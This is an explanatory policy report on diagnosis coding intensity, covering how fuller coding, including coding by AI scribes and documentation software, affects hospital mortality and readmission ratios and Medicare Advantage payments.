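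The objection to the example is fair, but the 16% figure reflects the coding habits of the time and doesn't limit how far a hospital could move its ratio by changing them. *A Simple Insightful Approach to Investigating a Hospital Standardised Mortality Ratio* (Mohammed and Stevens, 2013) traced the rise in one English trust's mortality ratio from 99 to 118 mainly to a fall in expected deaths. In a simulation in *Impact of ASA score misclassification on NSQIP predicted mortality*, correcting surgical risk scores moved a hospital's ratio from 1.08 to 0.99.

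### False codes and unevenly recorded true ones

If a code describes an illness the patient doesn't have, an auditor can find the error by examining the evidence about that patient and correct the record by deleting the code. A different problem arises when some hospitals record a true code more often than others. In the kidney example, an auditor should approve all 1,000 of hospital A's new codes. Reviewing A's charts would not reveal the omissions, which are at hospital B.

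An analyst can look for uneven recording by comparing outcomes for patients with the same code at different hospitals. Mohammed and colleagues do this by letting a risk factor's weight in the regression vary by hospital. If the weights differ greatly, the factor may not mean the same thing everywhere. In the kidney example, 7% of the coded patients die at hospital A and 10% at hospital B, so the test would flag the code.

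Giving each hospital its own weight would not explain why coded patients die less often at hospital A. A might code milder cases, some of its codes might be false, or it might treat kidney disease better. If it does treat the disease better, separate weights could adjust away a real difference in care. Mohammed and colleagues say that no statistical method separates these explanations, and they recommend "detective work" on how each hospital codes and admits its patients.

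### Medicare's predicted and expected readmissions

Extra diagnosis codes can lower Medicare's official readmission ratio even though the same codes enter both the predicted and the expected number of readmissions. The predicted number also includes the hospital's own estimated effect. If patients look riskier on paper but no more of them return, that estimated effect improves, which keeps the predicted number close to the observed one while the expected number rises.

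Shrinkage, the pull toward the average for hospitals with few cases, weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. MedPAC's *Mandated report* (2018) describes a hospital with 100 admissions, 20 expected readmissions and 24 actual ones. The model's adjusted number is 22, halfway between expected and actual, so the ratio is 22 ÷ 20, or 1.10. If fuller coding raised the expected number to 22 while 24 patients still returned, and the adjusted number were again halfway, it would be 23 and the ratio would be 23 ÷ 22, or about 1.05. Without shrinkage, the O/E ratio would fall further, from 1.20 to 1.09. Larger hospitals would keep more of the improvement because the model pulls their estimates less.

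MedPAC's simplified version of the penalty formula at the time multiplies the hospital's excess readmissions by the payment for an admission, then divides by the national readmission rate. At $10,000 an admission and a national rate of 20%, two excess readmissions cost the hospital $100,000. The extra coding reduces the excess to one readmission and the penalty to $50,000. The actual penalty is capped at 3% of the hospital's base inpatient payments.

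The new rule keeps the same method for Medicare's death rates, according to HFMA's *FY 2027 IPPS LTCH PPS Final Rule Summary* (2026). Because CMS scales the ratios to the national observed death rate, a general rise in coding can't make the national rate look better, but it can still change which hospitals appear above or below that rate.

The rule also replaces HCCs with individual ICD-10 codes in five mortality measures, beginning with payments for fiscal year 2028. The change improved the models in CMS's tests, but it may also allow a second code from the same HCC, which used to add nothing, to raise a patient's predicted risk.

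### How a clinic's codes reach a hospital's ratio

Some of the diagnoses in these models come from before the hospital stay. The heart failure readmission measure includes only patients with a complete claims history for the previous 12 months, according to the National Quality Forum's *Measure Worksheet 0330*. If a clinic's ambient scribe prompts a doctor to code kidney disease in March, that code can raise a hospital's expected readmissions when the patient is admitted for heart failure in October. A hospital near clinics that code thoroughly could therefore look better than an identical one elsewhere, even if neither has changed its own records.

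This route may matter less for deaths, because the previous year's diagnoses added little to the models Krumholz and colleagues tested. But their C statistics measured how well the models ranked patients, not how much a local change in clinic coding could shift one hospital's total.

The five revised mortality measures will also draw on Medicare Advantage plans' encounter records. Commenters worried that differences between these private plans and traditional Medicare would affect hospitals' scores. CMS replied that its analysis of data from 2022 and 2023 found no statistical difference in average adjusted death rates between the two groups, HFMA reports. That comparison of averages doesn't show whether a hospital scores better when its local plans code more diagnoses than plans elsewhere.

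### When extra codes have no effect

A code doesn't affect the ratio if its weight in the model is zero or if the model has already counted the condition from another part of the record. A code with a negative weight raises the ratio. A model that leaves out complications will ignore a diagnosis that arose during the stay if the hospital flags it correctly. Shine notes that hospitals don't always do so, and a complication marked as present on admission raises expected deaths.

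Some risk factors don't depend on how a hospital records them. Mohammed and colleagues ask whether a factor's recorded value would change if the same patient went to a different hospital. The patient's age, sex and neighborhood deprivation would stay the same, but the list of their other illnesses might change.

For everything else, hospitals have to record a condition equally fully, and the analyst has to refit the model to those records. Without the refit, equal recording lowers every hospital's ratio. Refitting the model while hospitals still record the condition differently usually leaves a gap between their ratios, as in both examples. The exception is a code that does not predict death at all, because refitting would reduce its weight to zero. If the 1,000 patients in the first example were the only ones with the new code, and they still died at the same 2% rate as everyone else, the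 hospital's ratio would return to 1.00 after the refit.

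## How AI coding tools work and how far they raise recorded illness

How far a ratio moves depends on how many diagnoses the software adds and which patients get them. Ambient scribes add diagnoses at the visit, and chart-review software adds them later from old records. Clinical documentation integrity (CDI) software adds them during a hospital stay or just before the hospital sends the bill. Any of these programs can raise the number of recorded diagnoses without inventing an illness if it searches more thoroughly for missing codes than for wrong ones.

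### From a conversation to a signed note

*AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare* (Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin, 2026) describes an AI scribe made by the company Abridge, which more than 150 US health systems use. The doctor records the conversation with the patient on a phone or laptop, and speech recognition software transcribes it. A language model rewrites the transcript as a clinical note, with the patient's history, the examination, and an assessment and plan. Another model checks the draft against the transcript and corrects or removes unsupported statements. The doctor reads the draft beside the transcript, edits it if necessary and signs it.

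The draft also draws on earlier notes and diagnoses already in the patient's record. This helps when the doctor and patient discuss a known illness without naming it, but it could carry an outdated diagnosis into the new note.

Diagnosis codes are usually assigned after the visit. Some AI scribes suggest ICD-10 codes and search the patient's history for possible diagnoses, according to ASPE, a policy office in the US health department. In other cases, separate software reads the finished note and suggests codes to a professional coder. In *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026), GAO, the audit agency of Congress, describes such software as already widespread and adds that newer tools may assign codes without a coder.

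An AI scribe's draft note can make a diagnosis sound more certain than it was. HCC Buddy's *AI scribe drafts can read more certain than the visit was* (2026) reports that researchers at the University of California, Irvine, compared 62,811 note sections before and after editing, and that clinicians added hedging to the AI text more often than they removed it. The wording matters because outpatient rules don't allow a code for a diagnosis that is only suspected. Scribes also leave things out, and a plan can lose an HCC when a chronic condition is missing from the note, according to HCC Buddy's *Ambient AI scribes omit more than they invent*. Errors in the notes can therefore raise or lower the number of codes.

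At the academic health network that Aslim and colleagues studied, doctors kept the AI draft in about 29% of sessions. When they kept it, they left 83% of the text unchanged on average, and they accepted more of it as they gained experience. The researchers take the increase as a sign of trust, but it could also mean that doctors check less closely over time. A suggested diagnosis would then tend to stay unless someone objected. Dai and colleagues advise health systems to turn off automatic acceptance and make doctors actively review the diagnoses.

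### Searching old charts for missing conditions

Most chronic diagnoses count toward a Medicare Advantage member's risk score only if someone documents and codes them again each year. Chart-review software can therefore look for heart failure that a doctor coded last year but not this year. It can also search notes, laboratory results and the patient's problem list for conditions that nobody has coded. A coder or doctor then decides whether the record supports the diagnosis. If it does, the plan submits the diagnosis.

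Software sometimes prompts doctors to add diagnoses before a bill goes out. Dai and colleagues note that hospitals have long used alerts in their electronic records to do this for risk adjustment.

The buyer of an AI coding tool can choose which conditions it looks for. For Mr. Smith, the patient in KFF's example, finding his obesity is worth $1,968 a year to his plan. Adding detail about his diabetes would bring the plan no extra money, though his doctor might find that detail more useful.

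The same software could also propose deletions. A diabetes code looks doubtful if the patient has had normal blood sugar for years and takes no diabetes medicine, and a program that reads laboratory results could flag that as easily as a missing code. HCC Buddy's *Coding intensity is climbing where AI documentation landed* (2026), written for professional coders, lists other entries to check, including a resolved condition that the draft presents as current and a chronic condition copied from an old problem list without a new assessment. If the buyer uses only the additions, the software automates the one-way review that whistleblowers have accused plans of doing by hand.

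### Prompts during a hospital stay

Medicare and many insurers pay for an inpatient stay according to its diagnosis-related group (DRG), a category with a set payment weight. Many kinds of stay have two or three severity levels, each with its own DRG. One secondary diagnosis from Medicare's list of complications and comorbidities can move the stay up a level.

Suppose a woman's hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, drops after she gives birth. The software finds the laboratory result but no diagnosis of anemia, so it alerts a CDI specialist, who asks the doctor whether the patient had anemia from blood loss. If the doctor adds the diagnosis to the chart, a coder puts it on the bill. Whether the laboratory result justifies the diagnosis depends on how far the hemoglobin fell and which clinical definition the hospital uses.

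Vendors often market this software on the revenue it brings in. *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026) collects examples from their marketing. One vendor, SmarterDx, advertises a 5:1 return from the first day and reports $11.3 million a year in new revenue at McLaren Health Care. A vendor has little reason to suggest a code that lowers a bill if its customers judge it by new revenue.

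A search designed to raise payment would differ from one designed to lower an O/E ratio. Once a stay has reached its highest payment level, another secondary diagnosis usually adds nothing to the bill, but it can still raise the patient's predicted risk in a mortality model. A hospital that wanted a better ratio could set the software to look for the conditions on a list like Shine's.

### Tuning on accepted codes or revenue

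A vendor can also make a tool one-sided by tuning it to the wrong measure of success. Suppose a program suggests 1,000 codes, of which 700 are correct, and busy doctors accept 900. If the vendor counts every accepted code as correct, the program appears to be right 90% of the time instead of 70%, and the vendor has no reason to make it more cautious.

Tuning a coding tool to increase revenue could make the problem worse. Suppose one code has a 30% chance of being correct and would bring in $2,000, while another has a 90% chance and would bring in $100. The first is worth $600 on average, even if reviewers reject it whenever it is wrong, and the second is worth $90. A program that ranks suggestions by expected revenue would show the first code above the second, though it is much less likely to be correct.

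Abridge's note-writing models do not update automatically from doctors' edits. Before each release, clinicians compare drafts from the old and new versions without knowing which is which. This is a sensible test of the notes, but suggested codes must be checked separately against the patient's condition. One developer of coding software says its product is more than 95% accurate at a five-hospital system, but GAO found few independent studies of these tools' accuracy.

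### Diagnoses per visit

The most direct figures on recorded illness come from two organizations that adopted scribes. At Riverside Health in Virginia, HCC diagnoses documented per encounter rose 14%, according to Abridge, which sold Riverside the scribe. A 2024 study found that documented diagnoses at Texas Oncology rose from 3.0 to 4.1 per encounter, or 37%. Dai and colleagues cite both results as early evidence that scribes may increase coding, but note that the extra diagnoses may be details that doctors used to leave out.

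These figures don't translate directly into risk scores, because CMS counts each HCC only once a year. If Mr. Smith's doctor records his heart failure at three visits instead of two, his heart failure diagnoses rise by 50% but his risk score stays the same. The score rises only if the scribe records a condition that no one else would have coded that year. The Texas Oncology figure covers all diagnoses, including those that belong to no HCC.

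It is also unclear how much either figure would have risen without the scribe. A clinic that buys one may also be running a documentation campaign, and its patients may change. Separating the scribe's effect from these would require comparing its users with similar doctors who did not yet have the tool. Controlled studies have mostly measured billing instead.

### Studies with a comparison group

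Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, compared 698 doctors who adopted a scribe at the University of California, San Francisco, with 867 who did not. They used a difference-in-differences design, which subtracts the change among non-adopters from the change among adopters. Their analysis of individual visits covered 1.2 million from January 2023 to April 2025. The outcome was relative value units (RVUs), the points Medicare assigns to each service to set its price.

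Adopters billed 0.04 more RVUs per encounter and saw 0.80 more patients a week, for a total gain of 1.81 RVUs a week, worth about $3,044 a year at Medicare's rates. That is less than a quarter of the $13,000 per clinician that one vendor advertises. Doctors chose whether to adopt, so adopters and non-adopters may have differed in other ways, although their billing had followed similar trends before adoption. Holmgren and colleagues could not tell whether the additional RVUs came from more care, more accurate coding or upcoding.

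Aslim and colleagues found a much larger effect among 1,868 doctors at an academic health network. The network gave doctors access to Abridge at different times without telling them the exact date, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those still waiting. Access raised work RVUs, which cover only the doctor's own labor, by about 35 a month, or 21%. Doctors saw five or six more patients a month and billed about three more visits at levels 4 and 5, the most complex.

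The paper concludes that the extra complex visits reflect care doctors delivered rather than more intensive coding. Its results don't establish this, because a count of high-level visits can't show whether the patients were sicker. The results also may not show a change in the mix of visits. If about three of every five or six additional visits were at level 4 or 5, that may have been close to the network's usual share.

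The increase in visits also seems too small to explain the 35 RVUs. A long, complex office visit is worth 2.80 work RVUs by the paper's figures, so six more visits would add only about 17. The rest presumably came from procedures or other services, or from higher billing for visits that would have happened anyway.

A randomized trial at the University of Wisconsin looked at diagnosis codes more closely. Sixty-six practitioners received an AI scribe in random order over 24 weeks and wrote 71,487 notes, 38% of them with the scribe, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*. The researchers scored how well the final billing diagnoses matched the note in a sample of 6,110 notes, using professional coders as the standard. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026)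 reports average scores, on a scale from 0 to 10, of 6.87 for notes written with the scribe and 5.94 for the others.

The higher score suggests that the scribe made notes and codes agree more closely. The score doesn't measure whether the number of codes rose, and a false diagnosis that appears in both the note and the bill would count as a match. Although the trial was randomized, practitioners chose which visits to use the scribe for, which weakens the comparison between notes.

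### Six health systems that bought scribes

Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* examines outpatient visits at six large health systems that had publicly announced their use of AI scribes. It reports that the share of new-patient visits billed at levels 4 and 5 rose by roughly 12 to 20 percentage points between 2018 and 2024, including a rise from 60.5% to 80.0% at one system. For established patients, the share rose by 7 to 12 points.

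Trilliant did not compare these systems with others that had no scribes, and much of the six-year period came before the tools were common. Visit levels were also rising nationally. In physician offices, the share of established-patient visits billed at level 4 alone rose from 38.5% in 2018 to 45.0% in 2023, according to Trilliant Health's *Changes in Coding Intensity Suggest How Upcoding Is Happening Across Outpatient Settings* (2025). That 6.5-point increase is close to the low end of the range for established patients at the six systems, although the two measures are not identical.

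A 2021 change in the billing rules for office visits probably explains part of the rise. Before then, a visit's level depended partly on how much of the patient's history and examination the doctor wrote down. Since then, it has depended on the complexity of the medical decisions or the total time spent. Similar rules took effect for emergency and inpatient visits in 2023, but the 2021 change matters more to Trilliant's six-system analysis because it covers only office and other outpatient codes. A scribe could still raise the level by recording decisions that the doctor used to leave out.

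Trilliant thinks fraud is unlikely because it would require a conspiracy among vendors or among doctors at unrelated systems. But billing could rise at all six systems without a conspiracy, because they face the same payment rules and a tool that only looks for missing complexity would push billing up at each of them. Trilliant's preferred explanation, more complete documentation, is also plausible, but the claims data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

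Because visit levels don't enter risk scores or expected deaths, Trilliant's results are only indirect evidence that patients' records now contain more illness.

### Complex stays and anemia after childbirth

Blue Health Intelligence's inpatient analysis focuses on diagnoses. Wennberg and colleagues examined claims from April 2022 to March 2025 for stays that a hospital could bill at more than one severity level. The share billed as complex rose from 46.8% to 59.8% at the tenth of hospitals with the fastest growth, and from 51.2% to 55.4% at the other hospitals.

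The hospitals in the fast-growing group were chosen for their growth, so a large increase there partly reflects that selection. They also started below the rest. If they had only caught up, they would have ended at 55.4%, a rise of 8.6 percentage points instead of 13. But they passed the other hospitals at the end of 2023 and kept rising, which catching up doesn't explain.

According to the report, the fast-growing tenth of hospitals drove much of the overall rise. If all the hospitals were the same size, however, that tenth would account for only about a quarter of it (0.1 × 13.0 = 1.3 of the 5.1 points), and hospitals where the change was gradual would account for the rest.

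The strongest evidence that some of the new codes were questionable concerns anemia from blood loss after childbirth. Wennberg and colleagues compared hospitals where the share of maternity stays with this code had grown by more than 30% with hospitals where it had grown less or fallen. They also checked how many maternity patients received a blood transfusion, a common treatment for serious cases. The last two rows of the table divide the transfusion rate by the anemia rate. This only approximates the share of coded patients who received a transfusion, because some patients may have had one without the code.

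| | Fast growth in anemia codes | Other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Stays with the anemia code, spring 2022 | 4.0% | 7.9% |
| Stays with the anemia code, early 2025 | 12.3% | 8.2% |
| Stays with a transfusion, spring 2022 | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| Stays with a transfusion, early 2025 | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Transfusions per 100 anemia codes, 2022 | 20 | 14 |
| Transfusions per 100 anemia codes, 2025 | 10 | 13 |

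At the fast-growing hospitals, anemia codes rose by 8.3 percentage points and transfusions by 0.4 points. Before the increase, these hospitals coded anemia about half as often as the others, so they may well have been missing cases. By 2025 they coded it more often than the others and had fewer transfusions per code. The added cases must have been milder on average, or some were not anemia at all. The transfusion figures don't show which explanation is right, because doctors often treat milder anemia with iron instead.

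One Blue Cross plan audited charts from a hospital system whose coding had grown unusually fast. Between 2022 and 2024, the share of the system's maternity stays with an anemia code rose from 2.9% to 23.5%. The plan and an obstetrician found that fewer than 20% of the audited cases met clinical criteria for the diagnosis. If those cases were typical, fewer than 4.7% of maternity stays in 2024 had an anemia code that met the criteria (23.5% × 0.2). The system might then have missed some real cases in 2022, but most of the later codes would be wrong.

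The plan had a financial interest in this result, and the report by Wennberg and colleagues doesn't give the number of charts or the exact criteria. The plan also chose the hospital because it was an outlier, so its error rate is weak evidence about ordinary hospitals. Still, the audit is better evidence of false diagnoses than a rise in billing would be, because someone compared the code with the patient's clinical record.

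None of this shows that AI added the codes, because Wennberg and colleagues had no data on which hospitals used which software. They inferred a role for AI from the timing and from vendors' announcements. They cite a fall 2024 survey of 43 nonprofit health systems, 45% of which were testing or using software that assigns codes autonomously. If that survey is roughly representative, many hospitals with such software were outside the fastest-growing tenth, so buying it does not always lead to a jump of 13 points.

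### How much to credit to AI

Recorded severity was rising in US hospitals well before AI scribes were common. In February 2021, the inspector general of the US health department reported that the number of Medicare stays billed at the highest severity level had increased by almost 20% between fiscal years 2014 and 2019. The average length of those stays fell, according to HCC Buddy, which is surprising if the patients were sicker, though hospitals may have become faster at treating them. The inspector general warned that such stays were vulnerable to upcoding. Human coders and older software produced this growth, so AI would be the most likely explanation for a rise after 2022 only if that rise exceeded the earlier trend.

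At most of the hospitals in the Blue Cross data, the complex share rose by about 8% of its starting level in three years. This is not obviously faster than the earlier growth, though the two measures differ: the earlier one counts Medicare stays at the top level, while this one is a share of commercial stays. At the tenth of hospitals with the fastest growth, the increase was about 28%. AI coding software is a plausible cause of the faster growth at those hospitals, but a larger CDI staff or a new consultant could have had the same effect.

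The American Hospital Association cites aging, chronic disease and a shift to outpatient care. These could explain a gradual national increase, but they don't explain the anemia codes well. Childbirth patients are not an aging population, births have not moved to outpatient clinics in large numbers, and neither trend would triple the codes at some hospitals while barely changing the rate elsewhere. The new rules for visit levels don't explain the anemia codes either, because they set doctors' fees rather than the DRG for a hospital stay.

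Wennberg and colleagues estimate that rising coding intensity caused about a fifth of a 9% increase in inpatient spending per member between 2023 and 2024. They compared actual spending with what it would have been had the mix of complex and simple stays not changed. This method would give the same result if patients had become sicker, so the estimate is closer to an upper limit on the effect of coding than a measurement of it. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher* suggests that AI-enabled coding may account for about $2.3 billion in spending, most of it on outpatient care. This estimate can't isolate AI's share because it doesn't include data on who used AI.

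People in the industry are more confident that AI has intensified coding than the published data justify. Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026), which summarizes a private workshop of hospitals, insurers, software companies and federal officials, concludes that providers' use of AI is increasing billing intensity. It also says that complex office visits had been growing for a decade, partly because patients were older and sicker. Axios reported in April 2026 that participants from both hospitals and insurers agreed that coding had intensified, especially in 2025, but that there was not yet good data for that year. Their agreement deserves some weight because hospitals and insurers have opposite interests, but it doesn't show how large the effect is.

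Scribes probably raise billing, based on the San Francisco and academic-network studies, but the amount varies widely between organizations. Results from Riverside and Texas Oncology suggest that scribes also raise the number of diagnoses per visit. The evidence doesn't yet show how much AI has raised risk scores or expected deaths. *Beyond Time Saved* (Ekstrom, 2026) reviewed six independent evaluations of scribes and found that most measured time and satisfaction, and that none made a structured comparison of AI notes with human ones. Ekstrom names an inflated problem list as one plausible failure that researchers could test for.

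The University of Minnesota School of Public Health is leading a nationwide study of scribes and coding intensity, which the school says can include the number of diagnoses per visit. To estimate the effect on risk scores, researchers would need to know when each doctor got the tool and count the distinct HCCs each patient had over a full year. They would also need to record how often doctors deleted a diagnosis, since they can't tell from additions alone whether the record became more accurate.

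## What Medicare Advantage shows about whether added diagnoses are true

Medicare Advantage, which covers about 35 million people, is the longest-running test of what happens when insurers earn more for recording more illness. Since 2010, years before AI scribes were common, the law has required CMS to correct for plans' fuller coding. Researchers have measured how much more the plans record by comparing them with traditional Medicare, where doctors have little financial reason to list every condition, but it has been harder to find out how many of the extra diagnoses are true.

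### Measuring the gap

MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) starts from the average risk score in each program. Plan members might score higher because they are older or poorer, so MedPAC also calculates a score from age, sex, Medicaid eligibility and residence in an institution, none of which a diagnosis code can change. It then divides one ratio by the other:

coding intensity = (plan risk score ÷ traditional risk score) ÷ (plan demographic score ÷ traditional demographic score)

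In 2024, the average risk score of continuing plan members was 1.186, compared with 1.028 in traditional Medicare. The demographic scores were almost identical, at 1.004 and 1.005, so plan members scored 15.4% higher than their demographics would predict. Including new members, who have no diagnosis history to raise their scores, lowers the figure to 14.7%. CMS's 5.9% cut reduced this to 7.9% (1.147 × 0.941 = 1.079), which is the uncorrected coding intensity.

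MedPAC's method assumes that people with the same demographics are equally ill in Medicare Advantage and traditional Medicare. If plan members were actually sicker, MedPAC would mistake their illness for coding. Adding race and the original reason for joining Medicare changed the estimate by less than one percentage point. Other researchers get somewhat higher figures. *Insurer-Level Estimates of Revenue From Differential Coding in Medicare Advantage* put the average plan score in 2021 at 1.26, 18% higher than the 1.07 for a comparable group in traditional Medicare. Jacobs and Layton (2025), whom MedPAC cites, studied people who switched from traditional Medicare to a private plan and estimated 18.6% for the same year.

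### The 5.9% cut and the V28 model

CMS cut plans' risk scores by 3.41% in each year from 2010 to 2013. Congress then set a minimum cut of about 4.9% for 2014, which rose to 5.9% by 2018. CMS may cut scores by more than the minimum but never has. In *CMS Effectively Rebuts MedPAC Estimates on Coding Intensity in Medicare* (2025), the insurers' trade group AHIP argues that this choice refutes MedPAC's higher estimates. CMS once called the minimum "sufficient to reflect the differences in coding patterns", as quoted in Better Medicare Alliance's *Coding Practices and Adjustments in Medicare Advantage* (2022). But the decision to keep the minimum is not a measurement of those differences, and CMS staff have since published a measurement that agrees fairly well with MedPAC's.

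The cut is also the same for every plan, although plans code very differently. Among the ten largest insurers in 2024, coding intensity ranged from about 8% below traditional Medicare to about 20% above it. Roughly half of all organizations, which covered 16% of members, coded less than the cut assumes and lost money because of it.

CMS's revised payment model, V28, removes or limits diagnoses that plans had coded much more often than doctors in traditional Medicare. CMS used it for a third of each risk score in 2024, two-thirds in 2025 and the whole score in 2026. Angina, for example, no longer counts toward the score. Plans had also reported diabetes with complications far more often than traditional Medicare did, and diabetes without complications less often. The plans may have described the disease more precisely or exaggerated it. CMS gave all the diabetes categories the same coefficient,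 so diabetes with complications no longer adds more to the score than diabetes without them.

MedPAC calculated 2024 scores under both models and found a gap of about 18% with the old one and 9% with V28. In June, MedPAC (2026) estimated that Medicare would have paid plans $10 billion more in 2024 under the old model alone. The table shows MedPAC's estimates for recent years, of which 2025 and 2026 are projections.

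| | Before the 5.9% cut | After the cut | Cost to Medicare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 17% | 10% | $38 billion |
| 2024 | 14% | 8% | $33 billion |
| 2025 | 12% | 6% | $28 billion |
| 2026 | 10% | 4% | $22 billion |

This fall doesn't mean that members' records became more accurate. V28 changed which diagnoses raise Medicare's payments to plans, but plans can still record the others. A doubtful angina code that no longer raises a plan's payment could still raise a hospital's expected deaths if the hospital's model gives it a positive weight.

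The projections also don't explicitly account for plans adapting to V28. MedPAC assumes that coding intensity would otherwise grow by 0.7 percentage points a year, the increase from 2023 to 2024 under the old model. In its previous report, it assumed 1.6 points.

### Reconciling the published figures

According to KFF's explainer, Medicare will pay plans $76 billion more in 2026 than it would spend on the same people in traditional Medicare, and coding accounts for $28 billion and favorable selection for $57 billion, although these add up to $85 billion, more than the total. Favorable selection means that the people who join plans tend to cost less than their risk scores predict, even before the plan manages their care.

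The $28 billion is MedPAC's figure for 2025. For 2026, MedPAC attributes $22 billion to coding, a figure Correa and Patil also report in *The Game(ing) isn't Over*, and $57 billion to selection. MedPAC estimates that without selection or coding differences, plans would have cost about $3 billion less than traditional Medicare. The total for 2026 is therefore 57 + 22 − 3 = $76 billion. MedPAC's total for 2025 was also $76 billion, which may explain the mix-up.

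CMS staff produced a lower estimate by calculating what V28 would have done had it applied in 2022. KFF reports that they found uncorrected coding intensity of 1.5% to 2.0%, compared with 10% under the model in use that year. Buck (2026) uses this result in *MedPAC*, a memo from the advocacy group Better Medicare Alliance, to argue that the commission exaggerates. But the CMS figure is for 2022 and MedPAC's 4% is for 2026, and coding gaps tend to grow. MedPAC's 9% for V28 in 2024 works out to 2.6% after the 5.9% cut (1.09 × 0.941 = 1.026). The three figures form a plausible series, from 1.5–2.0% in 2022 to 2.6% in 2024 and about 4% in 2026.

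### Where the extra codes come from

About half of the coding gap in 2023 came from chart reviews and health risk assessments. MedPAC looked for HCCs that plans reported from one of these sources in 2022 with no record of a doctor or hospital treating the condition that year. Chart reviews were the only source of 9.0 million HCCs, which brought plans about $24 billion in 2023. Health risk assessments were the only source of 5.7 million, worth $15 billion. The combined total is $34 billion, less than the sum of the two, presumably because some diagnoses appeared in both. About 80% of the assessment money came from annual wellness visits or introductory checkups, and the rest from home visits like those the Senate staff described.

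KFF's *Chart Reviews Increase Payments to Medicare Advantage Insurers* found that 62% of members had at least one chart review record in 2022, and that the added diagnoses raised the payment for one member in six. In a 2019 report described in KFF Health News' *Medicare Advantage Insurers Face New Curbs on Overcharges in Trump Plan*, the health department's inspector general found that more than 99% of the reviews examined had added diagnoses. Diagnoses that appeared only in chart reviews brought plans an estimated $6.7 billion in 2017. That is just over a quarter of MedPAC's figure for 2023, although enrollment also grew between those years.

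Plans also pay doctors to confirm suspected diagnoses, or give medical groups a share of the revenue from higher risk scores. Some plans use AI to pick the charts most likely to raise revenue. MedPAC's sources for this include 2020 publications from Optum, which UnitedHealth owns, and from Blue Health Intelligence. In a later analysis, Blue Health Intelligence blamed AI for hospitals' more intensive coding.

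### The 2027 exclusion

*CMS Takes Aim at Upcoding*, by Patil and Graham, reports that CMS expects its 2027 rule against counting diagnoses from unlinked chart reviews to reduce average payments by about 1.5%, or more than $7 billion.

The rule leaves most chart-review diagnoses in place. KFF found that unlinked reviews supplied only a third of them in 2022, and Medicare has since stopped paying for many of those under V28, particularly in vascular disease. Plans can also search harder for a visit to link to each diagnosis. Fiedler (2026), a Brookings Institution economist, cites an estimate by Jacobs (2024) that unlinked reviews raised average risk scores by 1.8% in 2021. If their contribution is still that large, CMS's figure implies that plans will recover only about 15% of the lost diagnoses, which seems low for companies that already search charts for diagnoses.

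Other changes will offset the exclusion. In January, CMS expected coding and population changes to raise average plan risk scores by 2.45% in 2027. It then dropped its plan to re-estimate the model's coefficients. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Will See Higher Payments* says CMS did this to give insurers more time to adjust to V28. Average payments will now grow by 2.48% instead of 0.09%, according to Cozeva's *CMS 2027 Final Notice*. Brookings' *Comments on the 2027 Medicare Part C and D Advance Notice* concluded that the 5.9% cut would probably remain too small even under the January proposals.

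Plans have a reasonable use for unlinked reviews. As critics of the rule point out in American Action Forum's *Weekly Checkup*, a new member may have heart failure that a previous insurer knew about but the new one has no record of treating at a visit. CMS's exception for people who switch insurers solves much of this problem. A bill in Congress, the No UPCODE Act, would go further than the rule and exclude every diagnosis found only through a chart review or health risk assessment. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the bill would save $124 billion over ten years.

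A link to a visit is also a poor test of whether a diagnosis is true, because a plan may be unable to link a real illness to a visit, and a doctor may record a mistaken diagnosis during one.

### Why true codes can also cause overpayment

The plans' main reply is that traditional Medicare records too few diagnoses. MedPAC accepts that this is part of the explanation, but its estimate measures how much more Medicare pays plans than it would spend on the same people in traditional Medicare, according to the USC Schaeffer Center's *MedPAC Findings Versus the Insurance Industry*. By this measure, plans can be overpaid even if every code they add is correct.

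Suppose a disease adds $5,000 a year to the cost of a patient who would otherwise cost $10,000. Doctors code the disease in 10 of 100 people in traditional Medicare, and a plan codes it in 20 of 100 equally ill members. In one version, 20 people in each group have the disease and traditional Medicare misses half of them. In the other, only 10 in each group have it and the plan's 10 extra codes are false.

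| | The 10 extra codes are true | The 10 extra codes are false |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease in each group | 20 | 10 |
| Average cost per person | $11,000 | $10,500 |
| Predicted cost without the code | $10,556 | $10,000 |
| Predicted cost with the code | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Average payment to the plan | $11,444 | $11,000 |
| Overpayment | 4.0% | 4.8% |

When the extra codes are true, Medicare pays for part of the illness twice, as in the kidney example. The model already spreads the cost of traditional Medicare's 10 uncoded patients over everyone without a code, which raises the base payment. The plan collects that higher payment for its healthy members and the full $15,000 for each of its 20 sick members.

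The overpayment is nearly the same whether the plan's codes are true or false, so an estimate of 4% can't show which they are. CMS should delete the codes if they are false, but if they are true, it needs to record illness equally well in Medicare Advantage and traditional Medicare or reduce the payments.

### Evidence from outside the codes

Medical records and laboratory results can be used to partly check whether added diagnoses are true. In a study by Oseran and colleagues (2025), cited by MedPAC, after adjustment for age and sex, obesity, high blood pressure, high cholesterol and chronic kidney disease were no more common in Medicare Advantage than in traditional Medicare, but diabetes was. But other researchers found that Medicare Advantage plans reported obesity 96% more often than traditional Medicare did, and moderate (stage 3) kidney disease 56% more often.

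These results make it unlikely that plan members have more codes for obesity and kidney disease because they are sicker. They don't show which program's codes are more accurate, since the groups are equally ill in both versions of the example above. To find out, an analyst would have to compare each member's codes with that member's measurements and count the false and missing codes.

The plans and Better Medicare Alliance also argue that fuller records help plans care for members, but one study in MedPAC's review casts doubt on this. Meyers and colleagues (2025) followed Medicare Advantage patients whose primary care doctor had joined a corporate practice, mostly in Florida, Texas and California. The patients' risk scores rose by 25% within two years and 35% within five. They did not use correspondingly more care, and risk scores based on their prescriptions did not rise. The new codes could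 still describe conditions that doctors were already treating, but they don't seem to have led to much new treatment.

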